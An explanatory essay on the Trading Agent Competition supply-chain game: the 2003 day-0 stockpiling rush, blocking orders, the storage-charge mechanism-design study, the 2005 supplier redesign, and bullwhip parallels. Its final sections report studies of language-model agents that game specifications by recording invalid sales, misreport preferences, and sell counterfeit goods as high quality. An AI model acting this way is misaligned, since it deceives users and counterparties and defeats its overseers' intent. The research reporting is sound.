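Setting the storage charge is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with choosing rules for people who will each respond in their own interest. Kiekintveld and colleagues treat it as a game with two stages. The designer sets the charge in the first stage. In the second, the six agents see the charge and simultaneously choose the size of their day-0 orders. Each charge creates a different game between the agents, with its own payoffs and equilibria. To choose well, the designer has to estimate where the agents would settle under each charge and then pick the charge with the best outcome.

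The designer in this model wants total day-0 orders to stay at or below some threshold, α. If *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the orders of the six agents, a charge passes when:

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₆ ≤ α in every equilibrium of the game that the charge creates

A charge must meet the threshold in every equilibrium because a game can have several, and the designer cannot choose which one the agents will reach. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a charge of 50% leads to two equilibria, with total orders of 1.8 and 4.2. The charge fails because the agents might end up at 4.2. A designer who knew how likely each equilibrium was could use an average instead. If a game has no equilibrium, the researchers look at the profiles in which agents have the least to gain by changing strategy.

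This test doesn't measure profits. A charge that bankrupted every agent would pass if it kept day-0 orders low enough, so Kiekintveld and colleagues had to consider profits separately.

### Deep Maize with an adjustable first-day order

The players were six copies of Deep Maize that differed only in how much they ordered on day 0, as in the Michigan team's study of the 2003 rules. Each copy multiplied the tournament version's request for 11,800 units of each component by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5.

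A profile's total is the sum of its six multipliers. If the six agents average 0.5, the total is 3.0, or 35,400 units of each component from each supplier. This is about a third of the 110,000 units that a supplier can make in the whole game at nominal capacity. The table converts the totals used below. Its last column assumes four parts to a PC and counts all 16 pairings of supplier and component.

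| Total multiplier | Units per supplier and component | Share of year's capacity | Enough parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 23,600 | 21% | 94,000 PCs |
| 2.7 | 31,860 | 29% | 127,000 PCs |
| 3.0 | 35,400 | 32% | 142,000 PCs |
| 3.3 | 38,940 | 35% | 156,000 PCs |
| 4.5 | 53,100 | 48% | 212,000 PCs |
| 9.0 (the maximum) | 106,200 | 97% | 425,000 PCs |

Even this simplified game took a long time to study. Six agents with six choices each can form 462 different profiles, and the researchers tested five storage charges (0, 50, 100, 150 and 200% a year), which makes 2,310 combinations of profile and charge. They played 2,670 games over six months and covered about 10% of the combinations. They averaged about 12 games for each profile they sampled, compared with about 30 in the earlier study.

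### Finding stable profiles from a small sample

With nine-tenths of the table empty, the researchers estimated the equilibria in two ways. For both, they began by choosing ten profiles at random for each charge and playing each profile five to ten times.

The first approach used those results to predict the payoffs in profiles that nobody had played. The team tried three standard techniques: one fitted a quadratic formula to all the data, and the other two predicted each payoff mainly from the most similar profiles in the sample. They could calculate the equilibria of the quadratic version directly. For the other two they used replicator dynamics, which starts with a mix of strategies and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average until the mix stops changing.

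The second approach was to search for profiles with a low epsilon bound, which here means the largest gain the researchers had found so far from one agent switching. Suppose all six agents choose 0.9 and earn $3 million each. The researchers play the game again with one agent at 0.6, and that agent earns $3.5 million, so the bound is $0.5 million. If they then try one agent at 1.2 and it earns $7 million, the bound rises to $4 million and the profile no longer looks stable. The researchers always worked on the profiles that looked most stable at the time, testing switches they had not tried before. After 12 to 32 rounds for each charge, their prediction was the range of total orders among all the profiles with bounds under $2.5 million.

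A cut-off of $2.5 million is fairly loose for a game in which the 2004 finalists averaged $1.7 million in profit. A bound can also be low only because nobody has tried the switch that would raise it. Some profiles in the predicted ranges may therefore be less stable than they look, and the search could have missed stable profiles outside them, as Kiekintveld and colleagues acknowledge.

### Lower orders, but not low enough

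Both approaches indicated that a higher charge reduces day-0 orders. The researchers found this agreement between such different methods encouraging, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because the learned payoffs came from the same ten random profiles that the search started from. Still, one would also expect a reduction from the rules, and nothing in the data contradicts it.

The effect was disappointingly small. At the tournament's charge of 100%, the different methods predicted totals from about 3.0 to about 4.5. Agents that responded sensibly to the new charge would still have committed between a third and a half of the suppliers' capacity for the year before seeing any customers.

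Actual orders in the tournament were somewhat above the top of this range. Perhaps some teams chose their order sizes when the charge was a fifth as high and then did not cut them enough. Deep Maize played with a multiplier of 1.0, above the average of 0.75 that a total of 4.5 implies. So the simulations explain most of the stockpiling as a reasonable response to the rules.

The researchers asked whether any charge could have brought the total below 2.0, a level they still considered too high. They drew a straight line through the upper ends of the predicted ranges and extended it beyond 200%. The line reached 2.0 at a charge of 320% a year. But when they simulated the game at 320%, the predicted range was 2.7 to 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%, and agents lost money in almost every case. Raising the charge further might have reduced orders to an acceptable level, but it would have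 ruined the game as a test of profitable trading.

The effect probably faded because agents could still avoid much of the charge by asking for later delivery, though Kiekintveld and colleagues do not give a reason. Suppose an agent can buy a $1,000 part for $560 on day 0, about what one 2004 finalist paid for its processors, or for the full $1,000 later. At a storage charge of 100% a year, storing the part for 97 days would use up the $440 saving. At 320%, this would take 30 days. If the part arrives ten days before the factory needs it, storage at the higher rate costs about $145 and the agent still saves $295. A high charge therefore discourages early delivery much more than early ordering.

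The charge also applied to stock that any manufacturer needs, such as a reserve of parts against late deliveries and finished PCs waiting for buyers. At 320%, storing the average agent's stock in the 2004 final would have cost about $24 million a game instead of $7.6 million, and the agent's small profit would have become a loss of about $15 million. Agents would have held less stock to reduce this cost, but they couldn't have held none.

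How badly the charge failed depends on what the organisers wanted from it. Customers ask for about 184,000 PCs in a year when demand stays at its minimum. A total of 3.3 is enough parts for 156,000 PCs, so with a charge of about 200%, agents might have stopped buying more parts than they could use in a slow year. But an agent that buys a third of a year's parts on day 0 still has fewer of the decisions left that the organisers wanted teams to study.

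### One rule and one kind of agent

The experiment is good evidence against raising the storage charge, the remedy the organisers tried in the middle of the 2004 competition. By these estimates, doubling or tripling the charge again would not have solved the problem. The results also show the risk of adjusting a rule in small steps and extrapolating from the effects. Orders fell as the charge rose from 0 to 200%, but a designer who assumed they would keep falling at that rate would have chosen a charge that made the game unprofitable and still left orders too high.

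Other changes to the rules might have worked. The researchers varied only the storage charge and kept the suppliers' pricing policy as it was, although the low price on day 0 was the reason to stockpile. The organisers rewrote the suppliers' rules for 2005. The researchers also didn't test combinations of changes. Testing five settings for each of two rules would have meant solving 25 games instead of five, which would have taken two and a half years at the same pace.

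Using copies of one agent probably affected the results too, though it's hard to say in which direction. The copies could change how much they ordered on day 0, but they couldn't separately choose delivery dates. An entrant facing a charge of 320% would surely have asked for its parts to arrive later, and might then have ordered more on day 0 than the simulations predict. On the other hand, Deep Maize had trouble getting matching sets of parts in the 2004 final, and an agent that handled this better might have needed smaller orders at the start. None of the copies could use a blocking order, although such an order had decided the 2004 final.

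The designer's goal was also too narrow, because it counted only orders that resulted from day-0 requests. A rule that moved the whole rush to day 1 would have met it. This was a real possibility, since several of the 2004 finalists already planned large orders on day 1.

Vorobeychik and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their estimate of a rule's best setting is consistent, meaning it approaches the true best setting as the data grows. This supports the method in general, but a designer can't use it to work out how far off the estimate might be after 2,670 games. Running more games with the same six multipliers also wouldn't show what a different kind of agent would do.

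### Empirical mechanism design since 2006

The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, which Wellman co-wrote, describes the storage study as the first explicitly presented as empirical mechanism design. This means choosing rules by simulating how agents would play under each candidate set of rules and estimating the equilibria from the results. It is useful when a designer can simulate the participants but can't write their payoffs as formulas, as is often true of tax or climate policy.

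Some later studies reduced the weaknesses of the first one. In 2010, Patrick Jordan and colleagues studied another Trading Agent Competition game, in which agents bid for advertising space beside search results. They varied rules such as the minimum price and worked out the equilibrium for each setting among the top agents from the tournament, so their results did not depend on variants of a single team's program. In 2017, Erik Brinkman and Wellman used the approach to choose how often a financial market should match buyers with sellers.

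These researchers still chose the candidate rules in advance. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, kept the two-stage model but let an optimisation algorithm propose the candidates. The algorithm tests a rule, scores it using the estimated equilibrium and uses the scores to select the next rule, so it needs no formula connecting rules to outcomes. The designer can also impose constraints, for example that nobody should expect to lose by taking part. Such a constraint would have excluded a storage charge of 320%. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020) added a search method that accounts for random error in simulated payoffs, and tested it on a model of online advertising exchanges.

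Each new candidate still meant estimating a new game from scratch. In *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, Gatchel and Wellman (2025) instead trained neural networks that take the rule as an input, so that one model covers a range of rules. They tested this on an auction in which five advertisers compete for four places on a search page and the publisher sets a minimum bid. They trained on minimum bids of up to 8, then looked for equilibria at 300 settings of up to 15. A simulated auction takes far less time to run than a simulated year of making PCs, which helps explain why they could examine 300 settings while the storage study covered only five.

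They also had to predict outcomes beyond the range of their data, where the straight line in the storage study had been inaccurate. One type of network predicted an advertiser's average payoff directly. Gatchel and Wellman ran further simulations to check the equilibria it proposed for minimum bids above 8, and rejected about 44% of them. Another type also used how much the advertiser valued a click and how good its advertisement was. They rejected less than 2% of its proposals, and could conclude that the publisher earned most with a minimum bid of roughly 6 to 8.

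The restricted choice of strategies remains a problem. Gatchel and Wellman gave their advertisers ten bidding strategies, then constructed a new one that chooses among the ten according to the advertiser's own circumstances. An advertiser in the equilibria they had found could gain by switching to the new strategy, so Gatchel and Wellman would need to solve the auction again with such strategies included before settling on the best minimum bid.

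## The 2005 redesign and the later years of the game

After the 2004 tournament, John Collins of the University of Minnesota led a deeper revision of the rules, which changed how suppliers promised, priced and shared out parts. Collins and colleagues write that the original game had two basic problems. Agents could manipulate it in several unintended ways, and a fairly simple agent could do well just by keeping its factory busy.

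### New rules for suppliers

*CMieux* (Benisch, Sardinha and colleagues, 2006), an account of Carnegie Mellon's agent, summarises the new supplier rules. Ulrich gives some of the new settings, as does *Market Efficiency, Sales Competition, and the Bullwhip Effect in the TAC SCM Tournaments*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and colleagues. The table compares them with the 2003 rules.

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
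| Future output a supplier will promise | all of it | about half |
| How it handles a day's requests | picks agents at random | considers all requests together and roughly maximises its revenue |
| Effect of other requests made that day on price | none | they raise it |
| Penalty for refusing too many offers | lower priority | higher prices and fewer parts |
| Agent's maximum price | not part of the request | part of the request |
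| Nominal capacity, units a day | 500 | 550 |
| Capacity at the start of the game | nominal | up to 35% above or below nominal |
| Storage charge, % of value a year | none | 25 to 50 |

The storage charge was now well below the 100% it had averaged in the later rounds of 2004, so the designers relied mainly on the suppliers to discourage stockpiling.

Pardoe and Stone (2009), in *An Autonomous Agent for Supply Chain Management*, explain how suppliers set prices under the new rules. A supplier takes its existing orders, adds every request it received that day, and schedules all of them as late as their due dates allow. It then sees how much capacity is left before each due date:

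price = base price × (1 − *δ* × share of capacity still free before the due date)

Here *δ* is the largest possible discount, which was 50% in 2003. The main difference from the 2003 formula is that the day's new requests now count as booked capacity.

Suppose *δ* is still 50% and an agent asks on day 0 for 8,800 units of a $1,000 part, the size of TacTex's largest request in 2003, for delivery in 100 days. The supplier can make 55,000 units in that time. Under the 2003 rules the agent would have paid $500 per unit, however many rivals sent the same request. Under the new formula it pays $580 if nobody else orders. If three agents send the request, they use 48% of the capacity and each pays $740. The supplier holds back half its output, so it can promise only 1,100 more units by that date, and a fourth agent would have to accept a small delivery or a later one. (Prices would be higher still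 if the supplier treated the reserved half as already sold.)

Reserving capacity also weakened blocking orders. A supplier that makes 550 units a day produces 121,000 in a game, but on day 0 it would promise only about 60,000. It could not have offered the 85,000 units that Deep Maize requested in 2003. Even if an agent tied up everything on offer, its rivals could still buy from the other half later.

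The reputation rule made blocking more expensive. Each supplier now tracked the share of its offered units that each agent bought. According to Pardoe and Stone, the minimum share was 75% for processor suppliers and 45% for the rest. Ulrich explains that a supplier considered agents with poor reputations after the others, whose requests had already pushed up the price.

FreeAgent's 2004 strategy would have suffered badly from this. An agent that refuses 50,000 units from a memory supplier on day 0 has to buy about 41,000 units from that supplier, without refusing any more, to get back to 45%. FreeAgent sold about 55,000 PCs per game in the 2004 final, which would mean buying about 27,000 units from each of the two memory suppliers. It would therefore have been penalized for the whole game on parts that it needed to buy later.

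Agents that did not want to block could avoid the penalty fairly easily. They could state a maximum price in each request so that they would not receive offers they had to refuse. They could also ask for a price on zero units to get the information that Deep Maize had obtained in 2003 by sending small requests and turning down the offers.

### Demand and down payments

The designers also made it risky to run a factory at full speed. In 2003, customers wanted about 2,060 PCs a day on average, and suppliers could provide components for about 2,000. In 2005, suppliers could provide components for about 2,200 and the six factories could build about 2,160, but customers asked for about 1,920 a day, judging by the tournament totals that Jordan and colleagues published in 2007. Ketter, Collins and Gini write in *A Survey of Agent Designs for TAC SCM* that an agent that always tried to keep its factory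 busy would probably end an average game with a large unsold stock. They also report that price wars were a large problem in the early rounds of 2005, until the agents that always ran at full production were eliminated.

Agents also had to pay 10% of the price when they placed an order. Collins and colleagues describe this down payment in 2010 but do not say when it began, and the designers of the 2005 agents do not mention it in their summaries of the rules. It was probably in force by 2005, because Ketter and colleagues say the game's design had been stable since then. The down payment can't have discouraged early orders much. On a $580 part due in 100 days, an agent would pay $58 in advance, which would cost it about $4 in interest at 15% a year.

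### Zhang's proposal for a real market

Zhang, of the University of Western Sydney, which had entered its agent Jackaroo in 2003, argued that adjusting the formulas would not solve the problem. In Zhang's view, the component market was not a market, because suppliers' output followed a random path regardless of demand, as in a planned economy, and buyers could only accept or refuse an offer.

Zhang proposed letting agents reply to a supplier's offer with a counter-offer on price, quantity or delivery date. The supplier would rank counter-offers for no more than the quantity it had offered above those for more. Within each group, it would favour the highest price, then the earliest due date, then the largest quantity. It would accept each counter-offer that met its minimum price and that it had the capacity to fill. Buyers would therefore bid against each other, as in an auction.

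Suppliers would also produce more when their average selling price rose above an expected 75% of the base price. If the previous day's average was 95%, a supplier with a nominal capacity of 500 would add 10 units to its daily output, on top of the usual random change. The largest price-driven increase would be 12.5 units a day, compared with random changes of up to 25. An agent that cornered a part would still have had some time to profit, since even ten days at full price would raise daily output by only about 120 units.

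To prevent late deliveries, Zhang gave suppliers a minimum output of half their nominal capacity and let them make long-term promises only up to that minimum. This limit resembles the reserve in the official 2005 rules.

Zhang then calculated how much agents would order on day 0. Suppose *n* agents all want parts by the same date, when the supplier can promise *K* units. If they order *Q* units in total, each gets a discount of:

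*δ* × (1 − *Q*/*K*)

An agent that orders more gets the discount on more units but lowers the discount. In equilibrium each agent orders *K*/(*n* + 1) units and gets a discount of *δ*/(*n* + 1). With six agents (*n* = 6) and a maximum discount of 50% (*δ* = 50%), the discount is about 7%. This is less than the 25% that suppliers would expect to give on average, so Zhang concluded that agents would have no reason to join a rush.

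The equilibrium is unrealistic because it is based on each agent's saving against the full base price. An agent that expects a 25% discount later would not accept a 7% discount on day 0. If we measure the saving against the later price, the same method gives total orders half as large and a day-0 price of about 71% of base. Agents would still order some parts early, but they would save less than 4% of the base price on each. This supports Zhang's conclusion that the rush would lose most of its appeal.

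Zhang built a working server, but tested it with an agent adapted from the simple ones supplied with the game, playing against five of the supplied agents. Day-0 prices were above the game's average. The supplied agents do not stockpile, so this result is weak evidence about what committed stockpilers would do.

The draft 2005 rules shared some features with Zhang's model, including maximum prices in requests and reserved capacity. They kept the simpler exchange of request, offer and order, so teams did not have to write agents that could bargain. Zhang complained that nobody had formally analysed how the new market would behave. The official suppliers also continued to vary their output at random, regardless of demand.

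### How far first-day orders fell

The 2005 tournament had 32 entrants, and TacTex won. The final rounds took place in Edinburgh from 1 to 3 August, according to UT Austin's *Computer science team designs smart agent, wins international supply chain manufacturing competition* (2005). Pardoe, Stone and VanMiddlesworth (2006), in *TacTex-05*, counted the components that agents ordered at the start of each of the 16 games on the last day. The table gives the totals for all component types and the average profits in millions of dollars.

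| Agent | Ordered on day 0 | Ordered on day 1 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex, in later games | 95,000 | almost none | 4.7 |
| SouthamptonSCM | 22,000 | 6,000 | 1.6 |
| Mertacor | 18,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Deep Maize | 40,000 | 7,000 | −0.2 |

The other two finalists, MinneTAC and Maxon, placed somewhat smaller orders and also lost money.

Using TacTex's highest figure, the six agents ordered at most about 210,000 components on day 0, or about 11% of what the suppliers could make in the game at nominal capacity. That share was 64% in the 2003 heat in which every agent stockpiled, and about 61% in unblocked games in 2004. The rush did not simply move to day 1. TacTex stockpiled the most in 2005, but it ordered only about half as much on day 0 as the average agent in that 2003 heat.

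Jordan and colleagues (2007) were therefore right that the redesign made buying on day 0 much less important. Their study of market efficiency also supports this. They compared the value that agents created in each game with an estimate of what a central planner could have achieved with full knowledge of supply and demand. The table gives their results for the finals, along with average profits.

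| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 60.1% | 54.3% | 87.7% |
| Customer demand that no agent bid for | 42.2% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Standard deviation of PC prices, as % of base price | 26.8 | 20.6 | 15.2 |
| Average profit per agent ($ million) | 4.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Agents served far more customers early in the game in 2005 than in the two previous years because there were fewer long waits for parts. Some of the improvement must have come from the 10% increase in suppliers' nominal capacity, and some from better agents. When Jordan and colleagues ran games under the 2005 rules with six of the simple agents supplied with the server, efficiency was only 54.4%, so the new rules alone did not guarantee an efficient market.

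Profits fell even though the market worked better. By 2005 the finalists were good at predicting each other's prices, and competition passed most of the gains to suppliers and customers. The redesign was meant to make agents manage a supply chain through the year, so lower profits alone do not show that it failed.

### Why TacTex still ordered early

TacTex's large orders show that day 0 could still matter. The agent analyzed the logs of earlier games against the same opponents. Leaving out its own orders, it worked out what each supplier would have charged for every combination of request date and delivery date. It then planned its purchases for the first 80 days. If it needed a part within 20 days, it always ordered on day 0. It ordered other parts on day 0 only if it expected prices to rise by at least 3%. For smaller increases, it waited until day 1, because by then it would have seen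 some customer requests.

TacTex's day-0 orders jumped after the first two games of the final and kept growing. Pardoe and colleagues suggest that large early orders may have raised later prices, which made early orders more attractive still. But TacTex removed its own orders from the price records, so any feedback must have worked through its rivals, for example if they moved their purchases to other dates.

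The early orders seem to have helped TacTex win. It earned less than SouthamptonSCM and Mertacor over the first 40 days, but much more between days 40 and 90, when it was using cheaper parts. After that its profits were similar to SouthamptonSCM's. The slow start was partly because an agent could send each supplier only five requests a day for each component. To fit 80 days of needs into so few requests, TacTex had to group its deliveries, and it accepted higher prices on the earliest ones to get lower prices later.

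Ulrich instead attributes the win mainly to the flexible short-term orders that TacTex used for much of its buying. In the final, components generally cost the same whether agents ordered them shortly before delivery or far in advance. Ulrich also found no significant relationship between how far ahead an agent ordered and its score, although only 13 games were usable. The two accounts are compatible, since TacTex could stock up for the first 80 days and buy at short notice afterwards.

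In a controlled experiment, Pardoe and colleagues ran 30 games between two versions of TacTex and four agents that had not reached the last day. One version kept the large opening orders from the end of the final, while the other could adapt. Against these opponents, day 0 was no longer consistently the cheapest time to buy. The adaptive version immediately cut its day-0 orders to the minimum its designers allowed, and earned $0.81 million more per game than the fixed one. An agent in 2005 had to learn how its opponents were buying, whereas in 2003 it could tell from the pricing formula that day 0 would be cheapest.

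By 2006, an agent could also earn more by waiting to order parts. Pardoe and Stone made that year's TacTex add up to 10% to the predicted price of parts ordered well in advance, so that it would delay an order unless buying early was clearly cheaper. In 30 test games, a version without this adjustment bought more parts and earned $1.42 million less. TacTex won the 2006 final with an average profit of $5.9 million. It gained its lead in the first 70 days by selling its PCs at higher prices, while the top three agents paid about the same for parts. Pardoe and Stone attribute the higher selling prices to TacTex's predictions of how PC prices would change.

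### The manipulation that remained

Collins and colleagues say the redesign eliminated the kinds of manipulation that could "subvert the purpose of the game". Collins had led the redesign, so he was partly assessing his own work. But dozens of teams had the rules and complete game logs, and had good reason to look for another exploit. They found none as damaging as the day-0 rush, which is reasonable evidence for the claim.

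Agents could still mislead each other about prices. The daily report showed only the highest and lowest price for each PC model, so an agent could sell a few PCs far below the going rate to make the market look weaker than it was. If most PCs of a model were selling for $1,900 and an agent sold one for $1,400, its rivals would see a low of $1,400 the next day and might cut their bids. Collins and colleagues write that this could push prices down at little cost to the agent, which might want lower prices if it had bought its parts for less than its rivals did.

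This threatened the game less than the rush had. A team could protect its agent by giving less weight to an unusually low price. The rush of 2003 was much harder to counter, and Deep Maize stopped it only by disrupting its rivals' first-day orders. To mislead its rivals, an agent also had to understand how they forecast prices, and forecasting was one of the skills the designers wanted teams to study.

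The game also had no single winning approach. In their 2007 study, Jordan and colleagues ran 2,110 valid games with six agents from 2005, dividing the six manufacturers into pairs and giving both members of a pair the same agent. In each of the 56 possible line-ups, at least one pair could gain by switching agents, and every agent did poorly against many copies of itself. The versions tested could not use information from previous games, so the study did not cover TacTex's method of adjusting its opening orders.

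### Later competitions

The basic design stayed in use after 2005. Researchers also added a side contest in which agents received situations from real games and competed only on the accuracy of their predictions (Pardoe and Stone, 2010, *The 2007 TAC SCM Prediction Challenge*). By 2010, when Collins and colleagues described the main game as a continuing competition, it had attracted more than 150 entries from 75 teams in 25 countries.

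A later contest, the Supply Chain Management League, uses a different simulation. Each agent runs a factory and negotiates its own contracts, bargaining over prices and quantities with several suppliers or customers at once. Mohammad (2019) introduced the league with colleagues including Amy Greenwald, who had worked on Botticelli. It is part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly event that began in 2010.

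Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that 20 teams qualified for the league in 2025. Eleven played a version in which goods perish each day, so agents cannot stockpile. The other nine played a longer-term version with storage costs and negotiated delivery dates. For the second year running, the winners of both versions relied more on rules of thumb suited to the game than on detailed models of their opponents. The winner of the longer-term version, AS0, set minimum prices that covered its expected production and storage costs.

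Progress between years had also slowed. From 2020 onwards, every finalist could beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 champion of the perishable-goods version was still the top performer. For 2026, the organisers planned a league in which agents would negotiate with people, and a separate contest that would reward agents for deceiving their opponents as well as for the deals they reached.

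## What the episode shows about agents that exploit their rules

### Three acts that people call gaming

Saying that agents "gamed" the 2003 tournament can mean at least three things. The first is that they bought parts early because the parts were cheap, which most agents did. The second is that they sent suppliers requests they never meant to honour in full, as Deep Maize and HarTAC did, and FreeAgent a year later. The third is that they broke the rules, for example by hacking the server to read their rivals' orders, but the published accounts contain no report of this.

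Whether an act was legal matters less in a simulated market than in a real one. The server controls what happens to every message, so agents were allowed to do almost anything they could do. Whether an act defeated the designers' purpose is a more useful question.

There was no particular order size at which buying early turned from sensible planning into an exploit. Every manufacturer orders some parts before it has customers for them, and Collins and colleagues write that even under the later rules, suppliers generally charged less for orders placed further ahead. But they also say that the game should reward careful management of risk, and an agent that bought a year's parts on day 0 had little risk left to manage afterwards.

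In 2003, Deep Maize's blocking order served the designers' purpose better than the day-0 rush they had overlooked, because it moved buying to the rest of the year, where they wanted it. The block looks worse at first because the designers had foreseen such requests and tried to discourage them with the reputation rule. They could hardly have banned them, since an agent that asks for a price must be free to turn it down. HarTAC and FreeAgent can't be defended in the same way. Each tied up only some of the parts, leaving its rivals short of them, while it bought heavily on day 0 itself.

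### Was the rush an artefact of the game?

Eriksson and colleagues, who built the game in Sweden, thought that competing to outsmart its design was tangential to the science. They also warned that competitions can lead teams to focus on winning and neglect testing hypotheses. But they granted that a scramble for supplies is realistic when a new market opens.

Estelle and colleagues called the tournament a "naturalistic experiment". They did not choose the entrants, so they could observe behaviour they would not have thought to model. They did not have to simplify the market enough to solve it algebraically. Because the rules were exact, they could rerun the game afterwards under controlled conditions. They acknowledged that it is hard to generalise from one game to other markets.

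The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Michigan team reports that people generally came to regard the suppliers' pricing rule as a design flaw. The date of the rush depended on that flaw, because real industries do not begin on a single morning with every order book empty. So did its size, because six agents could each order months of production without raising the price. But firms in any market may buy ahead when prices are low, and may cut their own prices to clear stock they have already paid for.

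The competition had also had an earlier problem with timing. In the travel game of 2000, the hotel auctions in practice stayed open until the last moments, and prices rose as agents bid. Bidding early gained an agent nothing and pushed up the price, so many agents waited until the end and bid all at once, when it was too late to change their travel plans. For 2001, the organisers closed the hotel auctions one at a time in an order that agents could not predict, so an agent that waited might miss the room. In both games, the rules made one moment much better than any other, and entrants found it. The 2001 change removed the advantage of waiting instead of fining agents for it. The 2005 redesign of the supply chain game worked similarly, whereas the 2004 storage charge was a fine that agents could partly avoid.

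### How real buyers inflate their orders

Companies that buy from each other often order more than they need. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, set out to explain why orders to suppliers swing more widely than sales to customers, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. One of their four explanations is rationing. In their model, identical retailers order from a manufacturer whose output is uncertain. If the orders add up to more than the output, each retailer gets a share in proportion to its order:

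units received = own order × output / total orders

Suppose ten shops each want 100 printers and the manufacturer has only 800. If they all order 100, each gets 80. A shop that orders 125 while the others order 100 gets about 98. If they all order 125, each gets 80 again, and the manufacturer receives orders for 1,250 printers when the shops want 1,000 in total.

Each retailer in the model balances the cost of running short against the cost of leftover stock. If supply were unlimited, it would stop at the quantity where one more unit would, on average, save as much money as it cost. When supply may run short, that quantity is too low. One more unit still makes no difference on average if the manufacturer can fill every order, but it helps if the manufacturer has to ration, because the retailer is then getting less than it wants. Lee and his co-authors prove that in equilibrium every retailer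 orders at least as much as it would with unlimited supply, and more under mild conditions.

The practice is old. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains* quotes Mitchell's 1924 description of retailers who wanted 90 units of an article and ordered 100, because they had learned that manufacturers would fill only part of each order. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang give modern cases in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article for managers also from 1997. When computer makers expected a shortage of memory chips in the 1980s, they placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first that could deliver and cancelled the rest. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, it could not tell which orders were genuine. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended, and the company lost millions of dollars on surplus stock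 and unnecessary capacity.

The chip buyers' duplicate orders resemble the blocking order in that the buyers did not intend to honour them all. But they wanted the chips and were not trying to keep them from anyone else. Buying on day 0 is more like what the grocery trade calls forward buying, in which distributors stock up because a manufacturer has cut its price. According to estimates in the same article, 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors were of this type. Lee and his co-authors consider forward buying rational whenever holding the stock costs less than the price difference. Agents in the supply chain game had to make the same comparison when they decided whether half-price parts were worth storing.

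The game differed from the printer case in two important ways. Its suppliers did not share out parts in proportion to orders, so asking for more did not improve an agent's place in the queue. They also never built extra capacity in response to orders, so the buyers bore nearly all the cost of the rush, whereas in the printer case much of it fell on the manufacturer.

The real remedies also show what was unusual about day 0. General Motors allocated scarce cars by each dealer's past sales, so dealers gained nothing by exaggerating. Suppliers in the game could not have done this on day 0 because nobody had sold anything yet. Some computer and retail companies used contracts that became binding in stages. A buyer sent a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, could change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then had to buy the final amount. In the 2003 game,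 an agent went from an optional request to a binding order in a single day.

### Three lessons, tested against the record

The 2003 reputation rule suggests that a later penalty may not deter an agent from taking an immediate gain. A delayed penalty can work, however, if the agent will still need what it stands to lose. The 2005 reputation rule also took effect only after an agent had refused offers, but the accounts of that year's tournament describe no successful block. By then, agents bought more of their parts over the course of the game and needed a good reputation to do so, although other changes also made blocking harder.

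The pricing formula also supports the common advice to judge a rule by how agents behave once they have all adapted to it. In mid-July 2003 the field was still making money, and the formula might have seemed harmless. Less than a month later, all six agents in one semifinal heat stockpiled components and lost money.

However, a designer who looked only at the equilibrium would also have gone wrong. In the Michigan team's simulations, only four of the six agents stockpiled in the stable outcome without a blocker. The simulated agents differed from those in the tournament, so this is not a direct test, but one would expect teams to overshoot the equilibrium if they copied a successful tactic without knowing how many others were doing the same. The tournament lasted only a few weeks, which gave them little time to adjust.

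Under some rules, designers don't need to predict how agents will adapt. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating what they want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents run by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in systems that assign participants to places. One was the Boston mechanism, once used for school admissions, in which schools fill their places first with the pupils who ranked them first. A pupil who honestly ranks a popular school first can be rejected there and then find their second choice already full. The agents misreported their preferences thoroughly when it benefited them. Strategy-proof rules worked even better with these agents than with people. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a game in which the value of a processor depends on whether the agent can also get a motherboard.

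Deep Maize's block is also an example of one agent's exploit undoing the harm of another's, though the evidence is good in slow years and weaker overall. The effect depends on how much of the rush an agent blocks. In the 2004 tournament, FreeAgent stopped only half of a rush, which left some rivals worse placed than if it had blocked every part, as Deep Maize had. A designer cannot rely on a team to choose the more helpful block, because the team will choose whichever earns it more.

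### Language models that find loopholes themselves

AI researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system meets the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the system's developers or users did not intend it. Stockpiling in 2003 fits this definition if we treat the organisers as the developers.

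The term also covers plain rule-breaking. In one of their eight tests, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter but has too few to meet its quota. It can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague, which is much closer to fraud than to buying components early. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the eight tests at least some of the time.

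In 2003 people found the loophole and wrote the code to use it. In more recent experiments, the models have found the loopholes themselves.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online marketplace in which the language model GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Each seller decided what quality of product to make and what quality to advertise. At the fixed prices, a seller earned $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality product, $1 on an honestly advertised low-quality one and $6 on a low-quality one advertised as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and their ratings took several rounds to appear.

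In a second version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Over five runs of each version, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to about 462. The share of sales that were counterfeit fell from 13% to 3%, and buyers and sellers both did better.

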